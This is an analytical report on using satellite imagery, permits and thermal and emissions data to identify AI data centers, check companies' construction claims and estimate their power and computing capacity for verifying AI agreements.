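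Cryptocurrency mines are harder to rule out than warehouses because, like data centers, they are full of computers and need a substation and plenty of cooling. Backup generators are probably the best way to tell the two apart. A mine's owner has less reason to pay for them, because a power cut reduces the mine's income but doesn't interrupt any customer's work. This is an inference from the economics of mining, and generators are a less reliable sign at the largest AI sites, where Epoch AI increasingly finds backup capacity far below peak power. An air quality permit can also help, since most places in the United States require one for diesel generators and the application often describes the whole project.

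### Differences between companies and countries

A site can be a data center even if it lacks one of the usual signs. In China, operators often put the substation inside a rectangular building, although Epoch AI notes that the cables coming out of the building remain visible. Substations in the Gulf may also be indoors because of the heat. Some data centers get their main power from a plant many kilometers away.

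Amazon's standard halls have no obvious fans outside, yet one site of this type can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

Analysts can compare a suspected site with a known one from the same company. Epoch AI recognized Amazon halls in Mississippi because they looked like others in Indiana. The method fails when a company changes its design. Cleanview, a firm that sells data on energy and data center projects, found three designs on Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio: older cloud halls, newer AI halls, and tents powered by gas turbines.

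Analysts can misidentify equipment even when it is in plain view. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The resulting estimate of 1.5 GW exposed the mistake because it was far too high for a building of that size, but a smaller error might have gone unnoticed.

### From cleared land to a running site

The Federation of American Scientists lists eight stages of construction: site clearing, data hall planning, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and substations, and commissioning. The table below combines the first two. Its last column is inferred from height accuracies measured on other buildings and on open ground, because there seems to be no published test that uses height models to follow a data center through these stages.

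| Stage | What an image shows | What a series of height models could add |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing and layout | Bare soil, tracks, a perimeter | Depth and volume of earth moved |
| Foundations | Dark ground layers, then pale concrete | Very little, because slabs are thin |
| Steel frame | Thin lines and their shadows | Unreliable heights |
| Roof | A closed, pale surface | The height of the hall and the share of it under a roof |
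| Cladding | New wall surfaces, if the view is slanted | Nothing |
| Cooling and power equipment | Rows of units, a substation | Rough heights of the larger units |
| Commissioning | Few visible changes | Nothing |

On open ground, the 0.50 m change limit from Loghin and colleagues corresponds to a 90% limit of about $1.645 \times 0.50 \approx 0.8$ m. Height models can therefore detect most leveling work, but not a concrete slab 0.3 m thick. A new roof 12 m above the ground is about seven times the 1.7 m threshold for a change in building height, so two models from before and after it was built would show it clearly.

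Steel frames are difficult to capture in a height model. A beam 0.4 m wide covers little more than one pixel in the sharpest images, and matching software compares patches many pixels wide, so the model would probably show a ragged surface somewhere between the ground and the top of the frame. Shadows are more useful. With the sun 60 degrees above the horizon, a 12 m frame casts a shadow 6.9 m long on level ground, or 23 pixels at 30 cm per pixel. For most other milestones, one dated image is cheaper than a stereo pair and works just as well.

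A data center typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the stages vary widely in length. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI, the developer Crusoe finished its first building shell within six months. At the Jupiter site in New Mexico, Cleanview found only foundations seven months after construction began. An analyst who sees no steel after six months can't conclude from that alone that a project has stalled.

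Commissioning is the hardest stage to see in ordinary images. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, examined a hall at Vineland Data Center 1 that already had cooling units on its roof. Thermal images showed that all the units were cold, so SynMax concluded that the hall wasn't operating. This is the company's own account, and a thermal image covers only the moment it was taken, but the example shows why installed equipment doesn't prove that a site is running.

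### The Ajman data center

In October 2024, the Emirati company Khazna announced a 100 MW data center in Ajman with 20 data halls. According to the announcement, G42's *Khazna Announces the UAE's First AI-Optimized Data Center* (2024), the project had "already broken ground", would take 15 months and would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. Fifteen months from the announcement would have been January 2026, so the schedule is consistent only if Khazna counted from the spring or early summer of 2024, or planned to start operating part of the site before finishing the rest.

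The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's announcements with dated images:

| Date | Company claim | Visible in the image |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | None yet | Two fenced construction yards with storage units |
| October 14–15, 2024 | Ground broken | Site perimeter and the line of a future road |
| April 3, 2025 | | Foundations unfinished, with bare soil in the east |
| April 21, 2025 | Steel structures complete | No image from this date |
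| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | | Pale material, probably concrete, laid over the dark foundation layer |
| August 22, 2025 | | Thin metal structures, with foundations still exposed in the east |
| November 13, 2025 | | Roof well advanced |

The claim about breaking ground holds up, but the April 2025 claim that the steel structures were complete doesn't, at least in the ordinary sense of the words. That claim comes from a release carried in Mid-East.Info's *Khazna Expands Infrastructure to Accelerate UAE's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which begins its account of the schedule "With the steel structures now complete". The Federation of American Scientists rejects the claim mainly because of the April 3 image. That image is 18 days older than the release, so on its own it can't rule out that the steel was finished in between. The images from May to August can, because a finished frame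 would have appeared in all of them.

The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". If the term refers to the metal frame in the images, the claim was at least four months early. The trade publication MEED repeated the claim but attributed it to Khazna, so the two articles amount to only one source.

The April release also moved completion of the "initial project phase" to December 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated in November 2026, still lists December as the completion date and puts the delay at more than a year. The original date already looked doubtful in the images by the spring of 2025, when the foundations were unfinished and at most six months remained.

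### Counting gas turbines at Colossus

xAI began operating Colossus in June 2024, partly on power from gas turbines at the site. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines that year and broke the limit by installing 35. The permit history is different. Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, reports that xAI first sought permits in the winter of 2024–25, after about six months of operation, and that no turbine had one until July 2025. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024) had complained to the county health department as early as August 2024.

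The application covered 15 permanent turbines. The Memphis Flyer reported that the county treated the temporary ones as a separate matter. The 35 turbines therefore exceeded the number in the application, but they did not exceed a permit limit because no permit existed yet.

| Date | Count | Method | Permit status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | 35 on site | Photographs from an aircraft | Application for 15 pending |
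| April 24, 2025 | More than 30 running | Thermal images from an aircraft | Application for 15 pending |
| Early July 2025 | 24 on site | Images reported in the press | Permit for 15 issued July 2 |
| October 19, 2025 | 12 visible | Satellite image | Permit for 15 in force |

The law center published the aircraft photographs on April 9, so some accounts date the count to April. Memphis's mayor then said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* reports that the thermal images contradicted him. The July count comes from Belanger (2025), *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*.

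The photographs established how many turbines there were, but they couldn't show which permit rule applied, and the legality of the extra turbines remained in dispute. Fortune (2025) reported that officials cited an exemption allowing operation for up to 364 days without a permit, while a lawyer for the law center said no such exemption applied to turbines. The county's pollution control board voted 6 to 1 in December 2025 to uphold the permit for the 15 permanent turbines, according to the Tri-State Defender. A month later, the US Environmental Protection Agency restated its long-standing policy that such turbines need a permit, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

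The Federation of American Scientists takes the October count of 12 turbines as a sign that xAI was complying. The number is consistent with the permit, but an image can't show whether the turbines met the permit's emission limits. The count also covers only one site. Floodlight reports that xAI had placed 27 more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second Memphis-area data center.

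Permit searches can miss a data center when the permit is in an affiliate's name. *Primary documents*, an anonymous compilation that quotes the Memphis permit, lists the permit holder as CTC Property LLC, an xAI affiliate, so a search of county records for only "xAI" could have missed it.

### A stalled project in Texas

Fermi America raised $746 million from investors in October 2025 to build what it called the world's largest data center, near Amarillo. It planned to finish the first million square feet by April 2026 and to have 1 GW of power by the end of that year. Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) compared the company's statements with monthly satellite images. Workers had begun clearing land in October 2025, but by April 2026 no building had gone up, and the site looked essentially the same as in February.

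Fermi's website described the initial phase of construction as "already complete", but in February, Fermi America (2026) told investors that it was "almost complete". Either statement could be consistent with the images, because the first phase might have meant only clearing and leveling the land. However, the images clearly refute the schedule. A single-story building of a million square feet (about 93,000 square meters) would cover roughly 930 pixels even in a free Sentinel-2 image.

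Cleanview compared the site with Abilene, where the first shell stood after six months. But the Jupiter site also had no buildings after seven months, and its foundations were still being built, so the comparison is weaker evidence of a stall than the lack of change between February and April.

Fermi's own statements support this reading. Its finance chief said in March that construction would wait for a tenant and financing, and the company told regulators that it no longer expected to meet its 2026 power target, according to Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026). The images couldn't have shown that Fermi lacked a tenant or how long the pause would last. In August, Fermi announced its first anchor customer and a new chief executive, according to Bleeker's *Fermi Lands Its First Anchor Customer And Names A CEO* (2026).

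### Wording that images can test

Both Khazna and Fermi used terms that have no fixed meaning. The Federation of American Scientists calls "breaking ground" subjective, and the phrase could cover anything from the first digging to full excavation. An analyst can ask the owner to replace such terms with something visible:

| Company wording | Possible meanings | Version that an image can test |
|---|---|---|
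| "Broken ground" | First digging, or excavation of the whole site | Excavation covers the full outline of hall 1 |
| "Steel structures complete" | Part of the frame, or the frame of every hall | The frame covers the full outline of hall 1 |
| "First phase complete" | Leveled land, or finished buildings | Hall 1 has a closed roof |
| "Operational" | A few racks switched on, or the whole site | All cooling units of hall 1 are installed, which still doesn't prove operation |

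Each version also needs a date and an outline on a map, so the analyst knows which image to order and where to look.

Khazna was more specific about a later project, the Abu Dhabi campus that includes OpenAI's Stargate UAE. In Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), an executive said that two 100 MW buildings had been enclosed within about a year of the project's announcement and had equipment on their roofs. He also said that installation was under way inside, which a satellite image can't confirm. Epoch AI's latest sharp image of the site, from November 2025, shows the two buildings only partly built. Checking the enclosure and rooftop equipment requires a newer image, but US companies restricted their images of the region in 2026.

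## Estimating power and computing capacity from visible equipment

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. An analyst who can count this equipment in a sharp image can therefore estimate how much power the site can handle, but not how much it uses. A site with cooling for 100 MW looks the same in the image whether it draws 90 MW or 30 MW.

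### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI publishes its method for this estimate. It has five steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling.
2. Count the cooling units, count the fans on each unit and measure the fans.
3. Estimate how much heat one unit can remove.
4. Multiply by the number of units and divide by a cooling overhead to get the IT power.
5. Multiply the IT power by the peak PUE to get the power of the whole facility.

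For the third step, Epoch AI fitted statistical models to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. One model predicts an air-cooled chiller's capacity from its number of fans, and a separate model covers cooling towers.

With $n$ units of capacity $c$ and a cooling overhead $k$, the last two steps are

$$P_{\text{IT}} = \frac{n\,c}{k}, \qquad P_{\text{facility}} = P_{\text{IT}} \times \text{PUE}_{\text{peak}} .$$

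The overhead $k$ is greater than 1 because power supplies and lights also produce heat. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Companies usually publish an average PUE, which is the facility's total energy use divided by its IT energy use over about a year. The peak PUE tends to be slightly higher because hot days require more cooling.

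Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest operators, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. For comparison, it cites an average PUE of 1.09 for Google in 2025 and an industry average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more.

An owner may declare "100 MW" without saying whether the figure covers the whole facility or only the computers. If it covers the whole facility and the peak PUE is 1.4, only about 71 MW is left for the computers.

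### A test in Omaha

One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. Epoch AI's model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute count as one cooling tower ton, which equals 4,396 watts:

$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396\ \text{W} = 211.7\ \text{MW}.$$

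The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the permit gives a flow of water, not an amount of heat. The heat removed also depends on how much the water cools in the tower, which the convention assumes is 10 °F (5.6 °C). With half that drop, the same flow would remove only 106 MW. The match therefore shows that the model can predict a tower's nominal rating from its fans, but not that the building produces 212 MW of heat.

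Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists a much lower estimate of IT power, 79 MW per building, and doesn't explain the difference. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, that load would need only about three of the seven towers. Spare towers and a smaller temperature drop could account for some of the gap, but that is a guess. An analyst who divided 210.5 MW by 1.1 would report 191 MW, 2.4 times the published figure.

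### From megawatts to chips

Sometimes a company discloses how many chips it has installed. Epoch AI then calculates the IT power from the chips, and considers the result more trustworthy than an estimate from cooling equipment:

$$P_{\text{IT}} = N \times p_{\text{server}} \times 1.14 ,$$

where $N$ is the number of chips and $p_{\text{server}}$ is the server power per chip. The factor 1.14, called the IT overhead, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers.

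More often the number of chips is unknown, and the calculation runs the other way:

$$N = \frac{P_{\text{IT}}}{p_{\text{chip}} \times o_{\text{server}} \times 1.14} .$$

The server overhead $o_{\text{server}}$ accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. Epoch AI calculates this overhead from data sheets for Nvidia chips. For other companies' chips, Epoch AI replaces both overheads with a single factor of 1.74, taken from Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 server.

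To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI converts the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its computing capacity. If each chip can perform $f$ 8-bit operations per second,

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \frac{N \times f}{1.979 \times 10^{15}} .$$

Nvidia's data sheets normally list twice the usable speed, because the listed speeds rely on a shortcut called sparsity that most work doesn't use. An analyst who forgets to halve the figure for a new chip doubles the estimate. Mixing up chip names can cause a similar error, because a GB200 contains two B200 chips. A GB200 NVL72 server therefore holds 36 GB200s, or 72 B200s.

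The type of chip is usually an assumption too, based on what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For example, Epoch AI assumes B200s for a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025.

The table below applies the formulas to a hall with 100 MW of IT power, first filled with H100s and then with B200s in GB200 NVL72 servers. The power and speed of each chip are Nvidia's ratings.

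| Factor | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Power of one chip | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| Server overhead | 1.82 | 1.53 |
| IT overhead | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| IT power per chip | 1.45 kW | 2.09 kW |
| Number of chips | 69,000 | 48,000 |
| 8-bit operations per second per chip | $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ | $5.0 \times 10^{15}$ |
| H100-equivalents | 69,000 | 121,000 |

The hall with B200s holds fewer chips but has 75% more computing capacity. Even for a single type of chip, estimates of the overheads differ. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten put 10,000 at about 10 MW. By those ratios, the same hall would hold 83,000 or 100,000 H100s.

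The Omaha estimates show how much the chip assumption can matter. Each building adds the same 79 MW, but the estimated computing capacity rises steeply as Google moves to newer versions of its own chip, the TPU:

| Building | Status | IT power added | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operational from April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | Operational from November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
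| 3 | Operational from June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | Projected for January 2028 | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | Projected for July 2028 | 79 MW | 401,000 |

Buildings 4 and 5 don't exist yet, and their figures depend on which chips Google will have in 2028. But if the projection is right, two buildings with the same IT power will differ tenfold in computing capacity.

### How large the errors are

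Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Capacity depends on the unit's operating conditions, including fan speed, which the Federation of American Scientists points out can't be seen in a satellite image.

Epoch AI says it hasn't seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. In other cases it had only a reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips, and the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value.

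These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned it partly on the same reference data and the largest error was higher before the tuning. A fair test would need sites that were not used in the tuning. In a further, more cautious analysis, Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

For an estimate of 100 MW, that means an 80% range of 71 to 140 MW. If the errors are lognormal, the 90% range is 65 to 154 MW. An owner who declares 100 MW could therefore have 130 MW without the estimate exposing it. If the analyst also doesn't know whether the chips are H100s or B200s, the 80% range for power corresponds to 49,000 to 169,000 H100-equivalents.

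Growth at a single site is easier to measure than its total capacity. If a site has two buildings with seven cooling towers each and adds a third with seven of the same type, its cooling capacity has risen by half, even if the capacity of one tower is unknown.

#### Fairwater

All these error figures assume that the analyst has identified the cooling equipment correctly, which wasn't the case for the 1.5 GW estimate at Fairwater.

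Mistaking air-cooled condensers for cooling towers has such a large effect because a cooling tower evaporates water. Suppose air enters a tower at 25 °C with 10 g of water vapor per kilogram and leaves saturated at 35 °C. Each kilogram carries away almost 80 kJ of heat. In an air-cooled condenser, the air picks up no water, so the same 10-degree rise carries away only 10 kJ per kilogram. Fans of the same size can therefore indicate very different amounts of cooling.

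Plumbing, vapor plumes or a permit can help tell the two apart. If the analyst still isn't sure, it is better to calculate capacity both ways and report both results than to choose one and attach a factor of 1.4 to it.

#### Abilene

Epoch AI had six sources for the power capacity of the Stargate campus in Abilene. Some reported it directly, and others came from the cooling and chip models. Their values ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent.

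The highest value is only 37% above the lowest, which is encouraging for such different methods. However, the six sources may not be independent. The developer, Crusoe, published information on both the power capacity and the number of chips in one report, so a mistake in its plans could affect both figures.

The Abilene figures also describe facility power. With a peak PUE of 1.4, a 147 MW building has 105 MW of IT power. Using 147 MW in the chip formula would overstate the number of chips by 40%.

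#### Colossus

The estimates for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis were less precise. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's calculations gave roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with an expected capacity of 300 MW. The Federation considers the two consistent, but the range would also have been consistent with a capacity of 220 or 450 MW.

The substations allowed a better estimate because the local utility had published some of their capacities, including 150 MW for one of them. The Federation inferred a similar capacity for another substation of about the same size. The utility's statements support this inference, since xAI was already receiving 150 MW and had requested 150 MW more, for which a substation was under construction. The comparison wasn't a blind test, because the utility made its announcement months before the satellite image the Federation used was taken. The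 estimate also depended on a neighboring substation of known capacity, which an analyst may not have in another country.

### What floor area and height can bound

An analyst who can't see any cooling equipment may be tempted to estimate power from the size of the building. The power per square meter varies too much for this to work well:

| Site | Power | Area | Power per square meter |
|---|---|---|---|
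| Ajman, as announced | 100 MW | 100,000 m² | 1 kW |
| Colossus, main building | 300 MW expected for the site | 73,000 m² | 4.1 kW |
| Facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents, per Koopmanschap and Barten | 10 MW | 2,000 m² | 5 kW |

The Colossus building's area comes from its architects, whom Epoch AI cites in a study of campus sizes. The area given for Ajman may include space outside the data halls, which would make its density look too low.

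At these densities, a hall 200 m long and 60 m wide could use 12 to 60 MW per floor. A warehouse of the same size might use almost nothing, so floor area doesn't provide a useful minimum for power use. Cooling equipment can provide one, because Koopmanschap and Barten report that cooling towers of the kind used at large data centers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. A row of them is therefore evidence of at least that much power.

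Height is useful mainly because it limits how many floors a building can have. If each floor needs 5 m, a hall 12 m tall has at most two. With 12,000 square meters per floor and 5 kW per square meter, it could use up to 120 MW. A declared 100 MW would then be plausible with two floors, but with one it would require 8.3 kW per square meter, more than at any of the sites above, so the analyst should ask the owner how the building is laid out.

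This upper limit rises as servers become denser. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes an Nvidia rack that holds 72 chips and covers about half a square meter. The 48,000 B200s in the earlier example would need 665 such racks, which would cover about 330 square meters, less than 3% of one floor of the hall. Aisles, pipes and electrical equipment take up most of the remaining space. Floor area can still reveal large errors. At 5 kW per square meter, the mistaken 1.5 GW figure for Fairwater would have required 300,000 square meters of floor.

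### The dispute over inferring compute

The Federation of American Scientists accepts that optical satellite images can't show chips, but says they can provide an independent check of construction and visible equipment, and support broad estimates of capacity. It was responding to the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation's summary of their view, the number and type of chips and the level of power consumption are all difficult to determine from images.

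Heim and Pilz are right about chips. The Omaha estimates change tenfold depending on which generation of TPU is assumed, and the generation can't be identified from outside the building. An owner can also replace the chips without changing the cooling equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, replacing three-year-old chips with new ones would roughly quadruple a building's computing capacity at the same power.

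The conversion to H100-equivalents also assumes that the building contains AI chips. The same work cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to computing other than AI. It concludes that inspectors should track both the chips, from the factory onward, and the construction of data centers.

The Federation has the better case on power capacity, because an estimate that is off by a factor of 1.4 can still distinguish a 50 MW site from a 200 MW one. But most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States, where permits and company reports help to correct the estimates. The error could be larger in countries where neither is public.

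### Heat as evidence of operation

Optical images show a building's capacity but not its use, so the date it starts operating is often a guess. Epoch AI dated the opening of Omaha's first building to six months after its roof was complete, when the equipment around it had looked finished for five months. This estimate is reasonable but uncertain, because finished cooling equipment can stand idle, as at Vineland. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to check whether a site is running.

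Thermal satellites could do the same without anyone near the site, if their pixels are small enough. A hall of 200 by 60 m covers about one pixel in a Landsat-8 thermal image, which mixes the hall's heat with that of the parking lot. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, has 3.5 m pixels. The same hall covers almost 1,000 of them, and one of Omaha's large fans is about 1.6 pixels wide. The satellite measures mid-wave infrared, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* Sunlight reflected from roofs adds to the signal in that band, so night images should be easier to interpret.

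Researchers have used coarser images to look for heat around data centers. The Pulitzer Center reports that 25 years of satellite images show a heat island at the Antel data center in Pando, Uruguay. A separate study of sites worldwide claimed that data centers warm the land surface up to 4.5 km away, but the blogger Masley argues that this effect isn't real. Replacing a field with roofs and asphalt warms the surface even if every server is off, so a warmer pixel after construction is weak evidence that the data center is running.

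#### What SatVu has shown

SatVu makes much stronger claims for its sharper images. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says the images can show when a data center starts running, often days or weeks before an announcement, and which substation and cooling units are under load. The example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) attributes the same claims to the company and adds no independent test.

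SatVu had no working satellite when it released the picture in January 2026. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* explains that the image came from HotSat-1, whose camera had since failed. The picture may well show which parts of the mine were warm, but SatVu gives no power figures or records from the mine to compare with it. SatVu also says that its monitoring works "regardless of weather", although clouds block thermal images.

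The best-documented use of heat measurements in 2025 was the aircraft survey of the turbines at Colossus. Like SynMax's check of Vineland, the survey only had to show whether equipment was on or off.

#### Why heat is hard to convert into load

No one appears to have published an independent test of estimating a data center's electrical load from satellite heat measurements. The Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imaging to future research.

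The difficulty is that a thermal camera measures radiation, while nearly all of a data center's heat leaves in moving air or water vapor. A surface of area $A$ at temperature $T$ that is warmer than its surroundings by a small amount $\Delta T$ radiates an extra

$$\Delta P = 4\,\varepsilon\,\sigma\,T^3 A\,\Delta T ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the emissivity of the surface and $\sigma$ here is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. For a roof of 12,000 square meters at 300 K that is 5 degrees too warm, with an emissivity of 0.95, this gives 0.35 MW. If the site uses 100 MW, the camera sees about a third of one percent of the heat, and the rest depends on fan speed, humidity, wind and the type of cooling. Running the fans faster can make the equipment look cooler while the load stays the same.

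An analyst could calibrate the images at a site whose hourly power use is known, then apply that calibration to other sites with the same cooling equipment. At least one operator would have to cooperate.

If a site burns gas to generate its own power, satellite measurements of its exhaust can help estimate how much it produces. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* compared satellite images from before and after the turbines at xAI's Colossus 2 site started up. It checked its method against two-week averages from emission monitors at seven US power plants. The method estimates NOx emissions in kilograms per hour, and converting these to megawatts requires knowing how much the turbines emit per megawatt-hour. Emissions of 60 kg per hour would mean 200 MW at 0.3 kg per megawatt-hour, but only 100 MW at 0.6 kg. The study demonstrated the method on turbines without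 catalytic exhaust cleaning, and the method can't measure a site that takes all its power from the grid.

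## Searching for sites that nobody has declared

If a government leaves a data center out of its declaration, the analyst has to find the building before measuring anything. Sharp images of an entire country are rarely practical. At $15 per square kilometer, the lowest price the Federation of American Scientists gives, one pass over 100,000 square kilometers would cost $1.5 million. At 30 cm per pixel it would also contain more than a trillion pixels. The search therefore starts with cheap, coarse evidence and saves the expensive images for the places that remain:

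1. Mark the areas where a large site could get power, such as those near high-voltage lines, substations and power plants, and add any places that turn up in records.
2. Screen these areas in free images for cleared land and large new roofs.
3. Buy sharp images of the candidates and look for cooling units, generators and a substation.
4. Confirm what is left with evidence other than images.

### Narrowing the area

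Records are usually the quickest way to narrow a search. Epoch AI read that the Amazon halls in Mississippi were somewhere in Madison County, and found them by looking over the county in Google Earth and noticing a large area of freshly cleared land. In New Albany, Ohio, it came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's. When Epoch AI can't find a site in the images, it searches text sources again and often finds a more precise address, for example in a permit.

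A government that hides a site won't publish a permit for it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests monitoring purchases of the equipment needed to build and run data centers. A large order of chillers, for example, may at least reveal which province to search.

Searching only near the power grid misses any site that generates its own electricity far from a substation. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid power a relatively easy way to avoid detection through electricity records, and it would defeat this filter too.

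Cleared land shows up in free Sentinel-2 images partly because healthy plants reflect much more near-infrared light than red light. A common measure of vegetation compares the two:

$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{\text{near-infrared} - \text{red}}{\text{near-infrared} + \text{red}} .$$

In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov found a detectable break in the vegetation index from construction between 2020 and 2025 at 19 sites. At 14 sites, the index fell by at least 0.15, with a median drop of 0.35. This shows that the signal exists, but Janosov already knew where the data centers were, so it doesn't show that a search would find them. Land is also cleared for warehouses and housing estates, and a desert like the one around Ajman has little vegetation to lose.

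Another way to screen coarse images is to search by example. Earth Genome's *Finding 5 billion chickens with human-in-the-loop AI model tuning via Earth Index* describes a tool that does this for large chicken farms. A neural network has already turned each 32-by-32-pixel patch of Sentinel-2 imagery into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. The user clicks on a few known farms, and the tool returns patches with similar numbers. The user can then train a simple classifier to refine the results. The patches may be too large for data centers. At 10 m per pixel, each patch is 320 m wide, so a hall of 200 by 60 m fills only 12% of it.

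A site is easier to find during construction than after it is finished. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* concludes that satellites could probably follow the construction of a data center on the seabed but would have much more trouble finding the finished installation. On land, construction usually takes well over a year, so an analyst who screens a region every few months has several chances to notice it.

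### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a region has 100,000 industrial buildings, and 10 of them are undeclared data centers. A screening program flags 90% of the data centers and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings. The number of alarms is

$$10 \times 0.90 + 99{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 1{,}009 ,$$

and only 9 of them are real. The program classifies 99% of all buildings correctly, yet a building it flags has less than a 1% chance of being a data center. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one building in 11,000.

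An analyst can still review all 1,009 alarms. At $500 per sharp image and 15 minutes per building, the review would cost about $500,000 and take one person six weeks. Sending inspectors to all 1,009 buildings would be much harder.

Narrowing the search area greatly reduces the number of alarms. If the analyst screens only the 10,000 buildings closest to substations, and all ten data centers are among them, the number falls to about 109. If two of the ten are elsewhere, the analyst will miss them regardless of the later steps.

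False positives have also been a problem for projects that map easier targets. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), a worldwide map of solar farms and wind turbines, needed a separate model to filter them out and warns that such filtering takes considerable labor. Data centers are harder to identify than wind turbines, which look similar almost everywhere, because their appearance varies by company and country.

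### What a second test does

Each test multiplies the odds that a building is a data center:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}} .$$

In the example, the odds start at about 1 to 10,000. One test multiplies them by 90, to about 1 to 111. If a second test has the same error rates and is independent of the first, it raises the odds to 0.81 to 1, or a 45% chance.

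The result depends on how the analyst combines the tests:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real sites flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Either of two independent tests | 9.9 | 1,990 | 0.5% |
| Both of two independent tests | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Both tests, but the second is fooled by 30% of the first one's false alarms | 8.1 | 300 | 2.6% |
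| All of three independent tests | 7.3 | 0.1 | 99% |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares a combination of methods to Swiss cheese, because the strengths of one method cover the weaknesses of another. The comparison fits the "either" rule, which flags a site if either test does. This rule misses fewer sites but nearly doubles the false alarms. Requiring both tests to agree removes almost all the false alarms but misses about one more real site. Searchers can use the "either" rule for cheap screening, then require both tests to agree before anyone asks for an inspection.

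A second test helps mostly when it makes different mistakes from the first. Two programs that look for rows of cooling units will both flag a cold-storage warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining images with electricity records, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night. They treat the two sources as independent, but they also report that cold-storage warehouses and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power. Thermal imaging has the same weakness, because bitcoin mines like the one in SatVu's image (2025) are hot too.

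A better second test is to look for something these other buildings lack, such as a delivery of AI chips. Comparing alarms with existing lists of data centers can also explain many of them with little effort. The commercial database of 451 Research, for example, covers more than 13,000 data centers in 130 countries. A listed site may still need checking, since it could contain undeclared AI chips.

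Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment have to be near the building, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider them useful for confirming a suspected site but not for finding one.

### Clymer's classifier

The Federation of American Scientists describes automated detection of data centers as "primarily conceptual", partly because it would need a large set of training images. However, at least one program exists, *Data Center Classifier*, which Joshua Clymer released in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that level, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The smallest was a university cluster.

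Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites above 10 MW were in the sample, and a perfect score on a few sites proves little. If a program finds all $n$ sites in a random sample, the lower 95% confidence limit for its true detection rate is $0.05^{1/n}$. This is 74% for 10 sites, 90% for 30 and 97% for 100. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't give a false-alarm rate, so readers can't work out how many alarms the program would raise in a real region.

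The four misses are also weak evidence. A program that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The largest missed site had 3.2 MW, and the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range.

### How visibility falls with size

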